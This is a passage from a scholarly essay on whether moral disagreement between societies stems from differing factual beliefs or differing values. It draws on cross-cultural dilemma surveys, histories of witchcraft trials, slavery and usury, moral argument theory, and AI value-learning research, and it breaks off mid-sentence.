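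However, participants may have doubted that the man's body would stop the trolley, as some of Liu and Ditto's did. Suppose two peoples both have a threshold of 2 net lives saved for pushing someone to his death. The first accepts that pushing will save five people, so the net gain is 5 − 1 = 4 lives and they allow it. The second thinks pushing has only an even chance of working. Since the man dies either way, the expected net gain is 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 lives and they forbid it. A researcher who assumed that both had accepted the story would wrongly conclude that the second people had the higher threshold.

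Bago and colleagues asked participants whether the story seemed realistic, but kept those who said it did not. In an earlier American study, Joshua Greene and colleagues excluded people who could not suspend disbelief and found that this made no difference to their results. That finding is reassuring about Americans, but it does not show whether people in other countries disbelieve the story equally often, which also matters when comparing countries.

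Couto, Pilati and Kakinohana (2025), in *Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures*, combined two international datasets, with 57 samples from 23 countries, to find out where the use of force affects moral judgments less. The effect was smaller in countries with strict social norms and in countries where people value mastery, which means getting ahead by actively changing one's surroundings. It was also smaller where people score high on dynamic externality, roughly the belief that fate or a higher power shapes events but that effort still helps.

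Dynamic externality is at least partly a belief about how the world works, so this study comes closer than the other dilemma studies to testing whether beliefs explain differences in verdicts. But the belief is very general. People who think that fate shapes events may be less inclined to hold the man on the footbridge responsible for the death, or their verdicts may reflect other differences between countries. With only 23 countries, it is hard to tell which differences matter.

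### A questionnaire in 25 populations

Psychologists who study moral foundations ask people directly about their general moral concerns. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to develop a new version of the moral foundations questionnaire. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most of the people psychologists have studied. Participants in the questionnaire rate statements from 1 to 5 by how well each describes them. The main comparison covered 3,902 people in 19 countries, about 205 in each. A survey company recruited them to match their country's mix of ages, sexes and political views.

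The averages for six of the countries on four of the six scales were:

| Country | Care | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Nigeria | 4.32 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.68 | 3.25 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| New Zealand | 3.84 | 3.22 | 3.48 | 2.58 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |

Countries differed most on purity, which includes chastity and treating the body as sacred. Egypt and Ireland were 1.68 points apart on purity but 0.37 apart on care. Atari and colleagues also found that people in countries culturally more distant from the United States scored higher on all six scales. The correlation with cultural distance was 0.43 for purity and no more than 0.25 for any other scale.

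Some of this may reflect how people use a five-point scale. Of the 19 countries, Egypt had the highest average on five of the six scales, and Japan had the lowest on five. Egyptians may care more than the Japanese about nearly everything, but they may also be more willing to say that a statement describes them extremely well. A crude correction is to subtract each country's average on the other five scales from its purity score. This reduces the gap between Egypt and Ireland from 1.68 to about 0.99, which is still large. The researchers warned against comparing countries' purity scores too closely, because people in different countries seemed to respond differently to several statements.

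They dealt with related societies by allowing that countries near each other might give similar answers. But distance is only a rough guide to shared history. Ireland and New Zealand are on opposite sides of the world, so a method based on distance treats them as almost unrelated. Yet many New Zealanders have British or Irish ancestors, and people in both countries mostly speak English. Their averages in the table differ by at most 0.17.

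The questionnaire also mixes values with beliefs about facts. One statement on the equality scale is "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." That is a prediction, and an economist who wants equality might disagree with it. On the authority scale, people say whether most traditions help keep society orderly, which is partly a question of historical fact. On the purity scale, they say whether it is better to use natural medicines than chemically identical artificial ones. Someone who agrees may value what is natural for its own sake, or may not believe the two are identical.

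Religion strongly predicted purity scores. Muslims averaged 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45. Some of this disagreement may be about what God commands, but the questionnaire did not cover that, or whether people would still value chastity if God had said nothing about it.

### Verdicts and beliefs in the same people

Few of these researchers measured both moral verdicts and the factual beliefs behind them in the same people. The much smaller study of the magistrate and the mob is more informative than the large surveys in this respect, because the Chinese and American students in it also said how much suffering they expected.

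Adding a separate survey of beliefs would not fill the gap. Suppose that in one country 70% of people believe that small children suffer when their mothers work, and 70% disapprove of working mothers. In another country both figures are 30%. These matching averages would not show that the belief explains the disapproval. They would appear if everyone who held the belief disapproved and nobody else did. They would also appear if 70% of those who held the belief and 70% of those who rejected it disapproved in the first country, and 30% of each in the second. In that case, belief would not predict disapproval within either country. Only a survey that asks the same people both questions can distinguish these cases.

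Bago and colleagues collected some of the missing evidence. They asked participants whether the story was realistic, had each one type a reason for the verdict, and made the data available to other researchers. Those researchers could compare countries using only the participants who found the story realistic, and count how many of the others gave a doubt about the trolley as their reason. A new survey could ask people how likely they thought it was that the man's body would stop the trolley, and then whether they would give the same verdict if they were certain that it would.

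## Moral change within a society: witchcraft, slavery, interest and recent opinion

The history of a single country often records what people believed and condemned, and when. If people stopped believing something and then dropped the practice it supported, the belief may have kept the practice going, but if they condemned the practice first, a later change of belief can't have been the reason. An English judge of 1600 and one of 1750 also shared a language, a legal system and most of a religion, so comparing them leaves fewer other differences to allow for than comparing Egypt and Ireland.

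Even if a belief changed before the moral code did, this doesn't prove that the change in belief caused the change in the code, because much else changed in the same years. Most of the people who left records were educated men, whose views may not have been typical. The code could also have changed between 1600 and 1750 without anyone changing their mind, because the adults of 1600 had died and later generations had replaced them.

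The main alternative to explaining moral change by changes in belief is that people came to care more about the victims. Sidgwick thought that growing sympathy had done much to improve moral codes. Greater sympathy and better information will often lead people to give up the same practices, so the most useful evidence comes from people who already knew the facts when they changed their moral judgment, and from people who learned the facts without changing it.

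### Witches

During the Second World War, the Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued in radio talks that all peoples know much the same moral law. Splice Today's *The Case for Witch-Hunts* (2014) recounts that a man had asked him whether the English were following that law when they put witches to death three hundred years earlier. Lewis answered that we don't execute witches because we don't believe there are any, and that if we thought our neighbours were using powers from the devil to kill people, we would want them executed too. He saw no moral advance in the change, and compared it to a man no longer setting mousetraps because he thinks he has no mice.

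In several countries, executions for witchcraft ended before people stopped believing in witches. If Lewis was right, they should have ended afterwards. The Spanish Inquisition burned people for witchcraft at Logroño in 1610, then sent one of the judges, Alonso de Salazar Frías, to investigate further. He compared hundreds of confessions and reported that he had found no evidence of a single act of witchcraft. In 1614 the Inquisition adopted rules of evidence so strict that its executions for witchcraft almost ceased, but it did not deny that witches existed. In England, the last hangings that historians are sure of took place in 1682. Joseph Addison wrote in 1711 that he believed in witchcraft in general but could not believe any particular instance of it. Parliament did not repeal the death penalty for witchcraft until 1736.

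So beliefs about evidence changed first. Suppose a magistrate thinks that hanging a real witch prevents 10 units of harm and that hanging an innocent woman does 20. If he is 90% sure of the woman's guilt, he expects hanging her to prevent a net 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 units of harm. If he comes to distrust confessions and is only 50% sure, the figure falls to 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so he will stop hanging people even though he still believes in witches.

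Lewis named the wrong belief, but this is still a change of belief. The magistrate might instead have stopped convicting because his values changed. If he stayed 90% sure of guilt but came to count an innocent death as a loss of 100 units, the value of convicting would be 9 − 10 = −1. An acquittal alone doesn't show whether his beliefs or his values changed. Salazar's reports are better evidence than a list of acquittals because he gave his reasons, which were about whether the confessions were true.

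Ordinary villagers seem to have gone on believing in witches, and thinking they deserved death, for longer. In 1751 a mob in Hertfordshire drowned Ruth Osborne as a witch, and the courts hanged one of its leaders for murder. The mob and the judges lived under the same law. Their most obvious disagreement was over whether Osborne could have done what her neighbours feared, which is good evidence for Lewis's view.

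His claim that "we" would all want witches executed is weaker. Britain still hanged murderers when he made it, but stopped in the 1960s. People in Britain today who became convinced that a neighbour had killed by a curse might want her imprisoned, but few would want her burned. Smyth mentions a crowd that cheered an eighteenth-century execution by slow torture, and infers that people then were much less sensitive to suffering. The crowd may have thought the man deserved it, but they could see that he was in agony, so a mistake about the facts can't explain the cheering.

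In 2022 the economist Boris Gershman reported that about 40% of people surveyed in 95 countries and territories believed that some people can cast curses or spells that cause harm. Mobs still kill suspected witches in Tanzania and Papua New Guinea, and Saudi Arabia beheaded people for sorcery as recently as 2011. But belief is far more common than killing. Laws that protect the accused are a poor guide to what believers want, because colonial governments wrote many of them. How people treat a suspected witch also depends on what they think a witch is. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard found in the 1920s that the Azande of central Africa thought a man could bewitch someone without knowing it. A man told that his witchcraft was making a neighbour ill would usually blow water on a chicken's wing as a sign of goodwill and wish the patient a quick recovery. The Azande did avenge deaths,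 but in cases of illness they wanted the witch to stop and did not think of him as the devil's ally.

Foresight therefore explains most of the change in verdicts on witches, mainly through doubts about whether courts could identify them. Sympathy may explain more of the change in how people punish those they think guilty. Circumstances did not change the effects of cursing, which was as harmless in 1600 as in 1750, but bad harvests and epidemics may have made people quicker to look for a culprit.

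### What slave traders knew

Moral change over slavery is harder to explain by changes in belief, because slave traders and slave owners could already see their victims. John Newton, who later wrote the words of "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the 1750s. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious and felt no moral scruples about it, and he looked back in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. He may have stopped believing that Providence had given him the work, but new facts about the trade or a new religion can hardly explain his change of mind. He already knew most of what anyone could have told him about slave ships, and he was an evangelical Christian both before and after the change.

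Most people in Britain knew much less. In 1788 abolitionists published a diagram showing how tightly captives lay in the hold of a ship called the *Brookes*. Traders assured a government inquiry that the captives' quarters smelled of frankincense and that the captives danced for pleasure. William Wilberforce told the House of Commons that the crews whipped them to make them dance. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions against the trade. The facts were new to many of them, and learning what the trade did to captives probably had a good deal to do with their opposition.

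Evidence about the ships seems to have mattered less in Parliament. After hearing it, the Commons voted against abolishing the slave trade by 163 to 88 in 1791. In 1807 they voted for abolition by 283 to 16. Members had learned little more about the ships between the two votes, but the slave revolution in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had ruined France's richest sugar colony, and the British navy had driven most French merchant ships from the Atlantic. France could no longer plausibly take over whatever trade Britain gave up, so Britain had less to lose from abolition. This may explain the change in votes, but it doesn't explain any change in members' moral views, since a member could think the trade wrong and still vote to keep it.

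### Whether the defenders' beliefs mattered

Defenders of slavery made many factual claims, including that captives would otherwise have died in African wars, that slaves lived better than English labourers, and that Africans could not manage their own lives. Someone who believed all this could have supported slavery while giving Africans considerable moral weight. If defenders supported it for these reasons, their disagreement with abolitionists was derived from different factual beliefs.

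Their conduct suggests that many did not. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, pointed out in 1852 that Southern states punished people for teaching slaves to read. Those laws would have been unnecessary if slaves couldn't learn. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in New Orleans, claimed that slaves ran away because they had a disease, which he called drapetomania, and he recommended whipping to prevent it. He accepted that slaves ran away but explained it in a way that didn't blame slavery. Liu and Ditto's readers similarly adjusted their beliefs about the death penalty to suit their moral views, though Cartwright had a much stronger motive.

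Abolitionists could dispute such claims. If a planter called his slaves lazy or dishonest, abolitionists could answer that slavery had made them so. Jorati (2025), in *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments*, considers whether arguments from slavery's effects on the enslaved helped the antislavery cause. These arguments were risky, because a planter could reply that people so damaged were not fit to be free. Jorati notes that opponents of slavery also drew on natural law, Christian theology, economics and self-interest. Someone who thinks that no person can own another can oppose slavery without knowing what it does to a slave's character.

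Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1809 that whatever talents black people had, talent was no measure of their rights, because Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him the master of other people. Yet Jefferson owned slaves until he died. Correcting his opinion of black people's abilities would not have freed his slaves, since he had already said that ability made no difference to their rights.

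### Ignorance that people choose

Michele Moody-Adams, who criticised Brandt's account of the Hopi, offers an explanation that falls between foresight and concern. She argues that people often support a cruel practice through "affected ignorance" of things they could easily find out. *Culture and Responsibility* quotes her as saying that this involves "a choice not to know something that is morally important".

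People have a reason to avoid the facts only if the facts would trouble them. Suppose a household in 1791 gains 2 units from a supply of sugar, and growing it harms the slaves by 5. A man who gives the slaves a weight of 0.5 would stop buying if he knew this, since 2 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5. If he likes sugar and suspects the truth, he has a motive to avoid abolitionist pamphlets. A man who gives the slaves a weight of 0.2 can read every pamphlet and go on buying, since 2 − 0.2 × 5 = +1. Choosing not to know is therefore a sign of some concern for the people harmed. The first man's disagreement with the abolitionists is derived, because he would agree with them if he knew what they know. But offering him information won't change his mind as long as he refuses to read it.

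*Culture and Responsibility* objects that ignorance is not always a choice. Aristotle, who thought that some people are slaves by nature, may have failed to see that slaves could reason as well as he could because, as an aristocrat, he seldom saw them do it. This is plausible, since a slave had good reasons not to appear clever in front of his master. But in the *Politics* Aristotle reports that other people thought slavery contrary to nature, and he recommends offering all slaves their freedom as a reward. So he had at least heard the objection, and his advice fits badly with the view that slaves could not benefit from freedom.

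### Anderson on abolition

If beliefs had been the main obstacle to abolition, good arguments should have done more to bring it about. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) argues that appeals to principles such as the Golden Rule largely failed against moral biases that racism and inequality had entrenched. A slave owner could agree that he should treat others as he would wish to be treated, but not count slaves among those "others".

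She gives more credit to what people learned by trying alternatives. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labour after emancipation, and asks what people thought these experiments were testing. One answer was the prediction that freed slaves would not work unless forced.

In Jamaica, sugar production fell sharply after slaves became fully free in 1838. Planters thought this confirmed their prediction, but many freed people had left the plantations and were working their own land to grow food. Both sides could agree that sugar production had fallen and still disagree about whether the experiment had failed, because planters judged emancipation by their crop and freed people judged it by their own lives. Anderson argues that freed people's resistance to their employers' terms helped to settle what free labour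 would mean. This could look like a change in foresight, because employers and officials learned what freed people would do. But freed people could also now make their wishes count, which is closer to a change in concern, although a planter may yield to a worker's demands without caring about him any more than before.

Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, also asks whether abolition was progress, and how we can know that people learned something when they turned against slavery without assuming that our present view is right. Westermarck had put much the same question to Sidgwick. It would be fairly easy to answer if people had rejected slavery after finding out that a factual claim in its favour was false, but it is harder if they mainly came to care about people they had not cared about before.

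Abolitionism was rare, which suggests that knowing slaves suffered was not enough to produce a movement against slavery. 80,000 Hours, in an interview with the historian Christopher Brown, reports that people in many civilisations questioned slavery and that slaves often rebelled, but that no enduring or successful campaign against it existed before the British one of the eighteenth century. Brown infers that abolition was not inevitable, since otherwise several movements should have arisen independently. Later movements could hardly be independent of the British campaign once it had spread, but an earlier one could have arisen at any time in the preceding thousands of years, when anyone who lived with slaves could see that they suffered.

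Foresight therefore explains part of the change among people who lived far from slavery, but little of the change among those who practised it. Much of the timing depended on circumstances, and in the American South it took a war to free the slaves. Concern best explains the change in people like Newton, but we cannot tell from the records whether he came to feel more for Africans, or had always felt something for them but never thought to question slavery until other people objected.

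### Lending at interest

Sidgwick borrowed from Stewart the claim that people condemn lending at interest where commerce is undeveloped. If that is right, people should have relaxed their bans as lending became commercial. Christian Europe did relax them, but slowly, and only after the Church had made its rules stricter. Trade was growing fast in Italy when the Third Lateran Council of 1179 denied communion and Christian burial to notorious usurers. In 1311–12 the Council of Vienne condemned as a heretic anyone who obstinately denied that usury was a sin. More lending may have led to more complaints, but Stewart's explanation does not predict stricter rules.

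The exceptions that lawyers and theologians made fit it better. They allowed a lender to claim compensation if making the loan had caused him a loss. Some later allowed him to claim the profit he would otherwise have made by trading with the money, a claim Thomas Aquinas had rejected. In 1545 John Calvin defended interest on loans to people who could profit from them, but not on loans to the poor. This is the same distinction as the one between commercial loans and distress loans in the invented societies A and B. Also in 1545, England permitted interest of up to 10%. It banned interest in 1552 and permitted it again in 1571.

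People still distinguish between kinds of loan. Britain abolished its general limits on interest in 1854, but since 2015 it has capped the cost of payday loans, which people often take out to pay for food or rent. Someone who approves of mortgages and disapproves of payday lenders applies one set of values to two kinds of loan. This supports Stewart and Duncker better than the dates do, because neither beliefs nor sympathies have had time to change between the two judgments.

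Foresight also played a part. Aristotle had called it unnatural for money to breed money. Before people could accept that lenders should be compensated for lost profit, they had to recognise that a lender gives something up. But a lender gives up more where there is more trade to invest in, so the loss grew at the same time as people came to notice it. We can't tell from the history of the exceptions how much each change contributed.

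Views on interest also depend on whom people care about and on their religion. Deuteronomy forbids Israelites to charge one another interest but lets them charge foreigners, although a poor foreigner would find it just as hard to repay. Many Muslims in busy commercial countries still avoid interest because they believe God forbids it, and use banks that share profits or resell goods at a mark-up. More commerce won't change their view while they hold that belief. Even so, circumstances explain more of the change in views on interest than they do for witchcraft or slavery, and there is little sign that Europeans accepted interest because they came to care less about poor borrowers.

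### Arguments and American opinion since 1972

Recent change is easier to study closely because pollsters have asked Americans the same questions for half a century. In 2019 the Swedish researcher Pontus Strimling and three colleagues used these polls to test what they call moral argument theory. They proposed that an opinion becomes more common if arguments about harm and fairness support it better than they support the opposite opinion.

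To score an opinion, the researchers show people a question, such as whether they favour the death penalty, and a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". People tick the arguments that support their own answer, and then those they expect the other side to use. The opinion's argument advantage is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(f_k - g_k)$$

where *n* is the number of harm and fairness arguments on the list, *f*<sub>k</sub> is the share of people who ticked argument *k* for the opinion, and *g*<sub>k</sub> is the share who ticked it for the opposite opinion. If 60%, 50% and 40% tick three arguments for an opinion, and 20%, 30% and 10% tick them against it, the differences are 40, 20 and 30 points and *A* is 0.3. Later studies added arguments about liberty.

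The theory assumes that these arguments can persuade everyone, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity persuade only people whom the researchers call moral conservatives. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set out a model of what follows. Let *L* and *C* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the opinion with the advantage, and let *M* be its share in the whole population. In each period they change by

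$$\Delta L = r\,[(1-L)M - (1-A)L(1-M)], \qquad \Delta C = r\,(M - C)$$

where *r* is the chance that a person hears another's argument and finds it persuasive, before any discount for the kind of argument. The first term in the brackets represents liberals who adopt the opinion, and the second represents those who abandon it. Because liberals resist arguments for the other side, the second term is smaller by a factor of 1 − *A*.

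Suppose half the population is liberal, half of each group holds the opinion, *A* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.1. In the first period *L* rises by 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.15), or one percentage point, and *C* does not change. In the second period conservatives meet slightly more people who hold the opinion than people who reject it, so *C* begins to rise too, even though what persuades conservatives has not changed.

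*Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country* (Souza, 2020) summarises the 2019 results. Liberals favoured the opinion with the argument advantage more than conservatives did on 64 of 74 issues, and the public moved towards the liberal position on 58 of them. Argument advantage explained about half of the variation between issues in how fast opinion changed over some forty years, which does not mean that arguments caused half of the individual changes of mind. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling says that support for same-sex marriage grew quickly because its supporters appeal to fairness and its opponents to authority and purity, while opinion on euthanasia moves more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

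### Which came first

The researchers scored the arguments after most of these changes had happened. As more people accept an opinion, they may find better arguments for it, so the opinion's popularity could have produced its advantage in arguments. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) addressed this problem in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* by publishing forecasts before the next survey results came out.

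The survey included 60 of the researchers' issues. They predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of these, compared with 50% expected by chance, and their predictions explained 13% of the variation in the changes. Their typical error was about 5.4 percentage points, a small but real improvement on the 5.7 points from a forecast of no change. The pandemic had forced the pollsters to replace interviews with a questionnaire that far fewer people answered, and the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol had probably shifted some opinions suddenly. When the researchers left out 14 issues connected with those events, their predictions had the right direction for 76% of the rest and explained 39% of the variation, but they had not planned this exclusion in advance.

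Evidence from outside the United States also supports the theory. Souza found the expected pattern in Brazil and mentions a similar result from Britain. The 2025 study covered 33 issues in 94 societies, and across the issues, argument advantage correlated at 0.63 with the rate of change, which corresponds to about 40% of the variation. Strimling or his colleagues took part in all these tests (he co-supervised Souza's thesis), so independent replications would be valuable.

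The following figures come from the 2025 study. A change of 0.64 means that the odds of holding an opinion multiply by about 1.9 in ten years, which would raise support for that opinion from 20% to about 32%.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change per decade (log odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | +0.64 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −0.24 |
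| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | +0.36 |
| Convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one | 0.31 | −0.06 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | +0.53 |
| Parents can be justified in beating children | −0.28 | +0.14 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | −0.38 |

Thirteen of the 33 issues concern sex, marriage or gender roles, and some are nearly the same question asked in two surveys. Recalculated from the published figures, the correlation is about 0.91 for those 13 issues and about 0.15 for the other 20, or about 0.3 if immigrants' rights are left out. Twenty issues are too few for a precise estimate, but the worldwide result depends heavily on a group of opinions that may have changed together for one reason, such as contraception or women's growing independence. If so, they are not independent cases, which is Galton's problem applied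 to issues instead of societies.

### Sympathy or belief in the polls

In the table, opinion moved against immigrants, beaten children and innocent defendants, all of whom should have benefited if sympathy had been widening everywhere in these decades. Strimling and colleagues suggest that support for immigrants' rights fell because migration increased and people worried about its economic effects, which their theory leaves out. That would be a change in circumstances, or in what people believed about them. The polls do not rule out a loss of sympathy for immigrants, and sympathy need not grow for every group at once.

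Beliefs also changed alongside verdicts. In 1977, 13% of Americans told Gallup that people are born gay, and by 2015 about half said so. Someone who thinks nobody chooses to be gay has a reason to think it unfair to punish people for it. But people who had already come to accept homosexuality, perhaps because a friend or a son was gay, also had a reason to adopt this belief. We can't tell from the national averages which change led to the other.

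Argument scores do not show whether people changed their minds because they learned a fact or because they felt sympathy, since the same argument can prompt either. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people short arguments on nine issues and asked for their opinions before and after. As the theory predicts, arguments about harm and fairness changed opinions in both groups, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity changed the opinions of conservatives. One harm argument was that pornography exploits women and puts them at risk of abuse. A reader who changed his mind may have learned about the risk, or may have already known about it and thought about the women for the first time.

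People also cite harm when they hold their view for other reasons. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes research on attitudes to decriminalising sex work. Supporters and opponents both said that harm was very important to their position, but how much people cared about harm in general did not predict which side they took.

Moral argument theory also allows people to change their moral views without learning new facts or caring more about others. A man may always have thought that the law should treat people equally and known that gay couples could not marry, but never connected the two. When a colleague says that the ban is unfair, he agrees, though he has learned no new fact about gay couples and need not care about them more than before. Their earlier disagreement counts as fundamental because they already agreed on the facts, even though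 a single remark ended it.

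## Inferring values from verdicts when beliefs are unknown, since 2000

A system that tries to learn what people value faces the problem Brandt had among the Hopi, usually with less evidence. Brandt could ask people why they condemned an act, but most such systems have only a record of what people chose.

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from their choices, judgements or behaviour. The designers assume an account of how values and beliefs together produce a choice, and a program then infers the values that would best explain the recorded choices. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. A program that assumes he knows what is in the can will conclude that he likes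 anchovies. A program with earlier evidence that he hates them can conclude that he made a mistake.

Designers commonly assume that people choose an option more often the more good they expect from it:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\alpha U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha U(b)}}$$

Here *U*(*a*) is the good a person expects from option *a*, the sum runs over all the options, and *α* measures how reliably he picks the better ones. If two options differ by 2 units and *α* is 1, he picks the better one about 88% of the time. But *U* depends on his beliefs about what will happen as well as on his values, so nobody can learn his values from his choices without assuming or inferring something about his beliefs.

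### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function sets the reward for each situation or action. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem by starting with behaviour they assumed to be optimal and looking for the reward function behind it. Their main difficulty was that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives zero reward to everything fits any behaviour, since it makes no action better than another. Ng and Russell therefore suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

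Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists had been solving much the same problem since the 1980s. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. But a driver who never takes a certain bridge may dislike it, or may wrongly believe that it is closed. Rawat and Rust report that researchers usually deal with this problem by assuming that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. When researchers already know what someone wants, they can instead infer that person's beliefs from their choices. For example, a tennis player wants to win, so his serves can reveal what he believes about his chances.

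The usual solution fails for the invented society C, which forbids lending at interest because its people wrongly believe that most borrowers are in distress. If a program assumes that they know the true figure of 10%, it has to explain the ban by their values, and it will get those values wrong. It could infer that they count a distressed borrower's loss at more than 3.6 times its size, since 0.1 × 10 × 3.6 equals the 0.9 × 4 that commercial borrowers gain, or that they object to interest as such.

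### Why more verdicts may not help

Values are identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would single out one set of them. Some failures of identifiability are harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which options a person prefers. Confusing beliefs with concern is a harmful failure, as a more general version of the lending example shows.

Let a distress loan cost the borrower *L* and a commercial loan bring him a gain of *G*. If people believe that a share *p* of loans are distress loans and give distressed borrowers a weight *w*, they forbid lending when

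$$w \cdot \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{G}{L}$$

The left side is the weight multiplied by the perceived odds that a loan is a distress loan. People who give distressed borrowers full weight and think half of all loans are distress loans get 1 × 1 = 1. People who give them a weight of 0.25 and think 80% are distress loans get 0.25 × 4 = 1. Both groups will give the same verdict however much is at stake for the borrowers. A program that varied *L* and *G* indefinitely would still learn only the product of weight and odds.

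Separating people's beliefs from the weight they give to a distressed borrower's loss requires a different kind of question. If people are told that half of the borrowers are in distress, and they accept this, only the weight remains unknown. People who give the loss full weight will then forbid lending whenever the commercial gain is smaller than the loss. People who give it a weight of 0.25 will forbid lending only when the gain is less than a quarter of the loss.

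### Modelling people who are ignorant or tempted

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer values and mistakes together. Their program took many possible combinations of preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation, and calculated how probable each was given what a simulated person did.

In one example, a person walks around a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. She takes a long route to the café, although a shorter one passes a donut shop. She may be avoiding temptation. But if the noodle shop was closed, she may have headed there without knowing that, then settled for the café. This second explanation works only if she likes noodles and believed the shop was open. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of whether she likes noodles.

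Evans and his colleagues also asked people to explain such walks in their own words. The three kinds of explanation that best fitted their answers were the three the model ranked highest. In a test of temptation, the simulated person went to the donut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 0.59 probability that she really preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people said she did. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split.

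Agreement with human guesses is a weak standard because the guesses may be wrong. It would be especially weak for moral codes, since people often misjudge the reasons for foreign customs. Evans and colleagues called for better standards and acknowledged that a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences. When several explanations fit equally well, the program's answer depends on how probable its designers assumed each one was beforehand.

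### Any values can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much the inferred values depend on such starting assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which covers everything that turns wants into behaviour, including false beliefs, biases and forgetfulness. Even if a program has a full description of how the person would behave in every situation, it still has to divide that behaviour into *p* and *R*. Every reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because there is always a planner that would produce it regardless of what the person wants, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any values.

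Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would output it, and found that some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that the person wants nothing and simply behaves as he does. Another is that at every moment he wants to do exactly what he is doing. A realistic account would be longer because it would have to describe people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

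Simplicity also cannot distinguish a set of values from its opposite. Any account of what a person wants and how he plans can be reversed in both respects, and the reversed account predicts the same behaviour and is about as long. In the reversed account of society C, people want to see distressed borrowers ruined but always choose whatever they expect to defeat their own wishes.

The proof that any reward function can fit is very short and hard to dispute. The argument about simplicity is less certain, because a program's length depends on the computer language, and the case that realistic accounts are long is mostly informal. Still, nobody would seriously accept the reversed account of C. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to "normative assumptions" that people share about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They argue that designers have to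 supply these assumptions because no program can learn them from behaviour alone.

This is a particular problem for comparing moral codes, because such assumptions may vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A program built on American assumptions about what makes sense might attribute an Indian custom to a strange value, when the people who follow it have an ordinary value and a belief unfamiliar to Americans.

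Interviews do not avoid the problem entirely, because answering a question is also behaviour, and someone could invent a perverse explanation for any transcript. A statement such as "most borrowers are desperate" is evidence about beliefs only if people who believe it are more likely to say it than people who don't. This assumption is modest, but it cannot be verified from the transcript alone.

### People who are still learning

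Later researchers have mostly added assumptions instead of trying to do without them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that earlier work assumed a person's way of choosing stays the same over time. But people are often still finding out what they like, as when someone tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. The researchers asked what an observer could learn from such a person's choices without seeing how much he enjoyed each one.

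They first considered a learner whose average loss from choosing worse options eventually shrinks to zero. An observer can do nearly as well as he does by copying his last choice, but no method is guaranteed to find how much better his favourite is than the rest, however long the observer watches. They also considered a learner who follows the choice rule given earlier, with some randomness, and whose estimates of each option's value approach the truth. An observer who knows how random his choices are can work out how strong his preferences are from how often he picks each option. For example, the observer can calculate how much better one of two options is for him if he picks it 88% of the time, but can tell only that it is better if he always picks it.

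Both results require the person to learn from experience. This is reasonable for films, since a viewer soon knows whether he enjoyed one, but much less so for society C, because a ban on lending prevents people from seeing how commercial loans turn out. Their false belief could last for generations, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer no guarantee for that case.

### Separating goals from beliefs

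Many AI systems now learn from comparisons. People see two short stretches of behaviour, or two answers to a question, and say which is better. A program then looks for a reward function that fits their choices. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compared three models of how people make such choices. Each gives a score to a stretch of *T* steps, and people tend to choose the stretch with the higher score:

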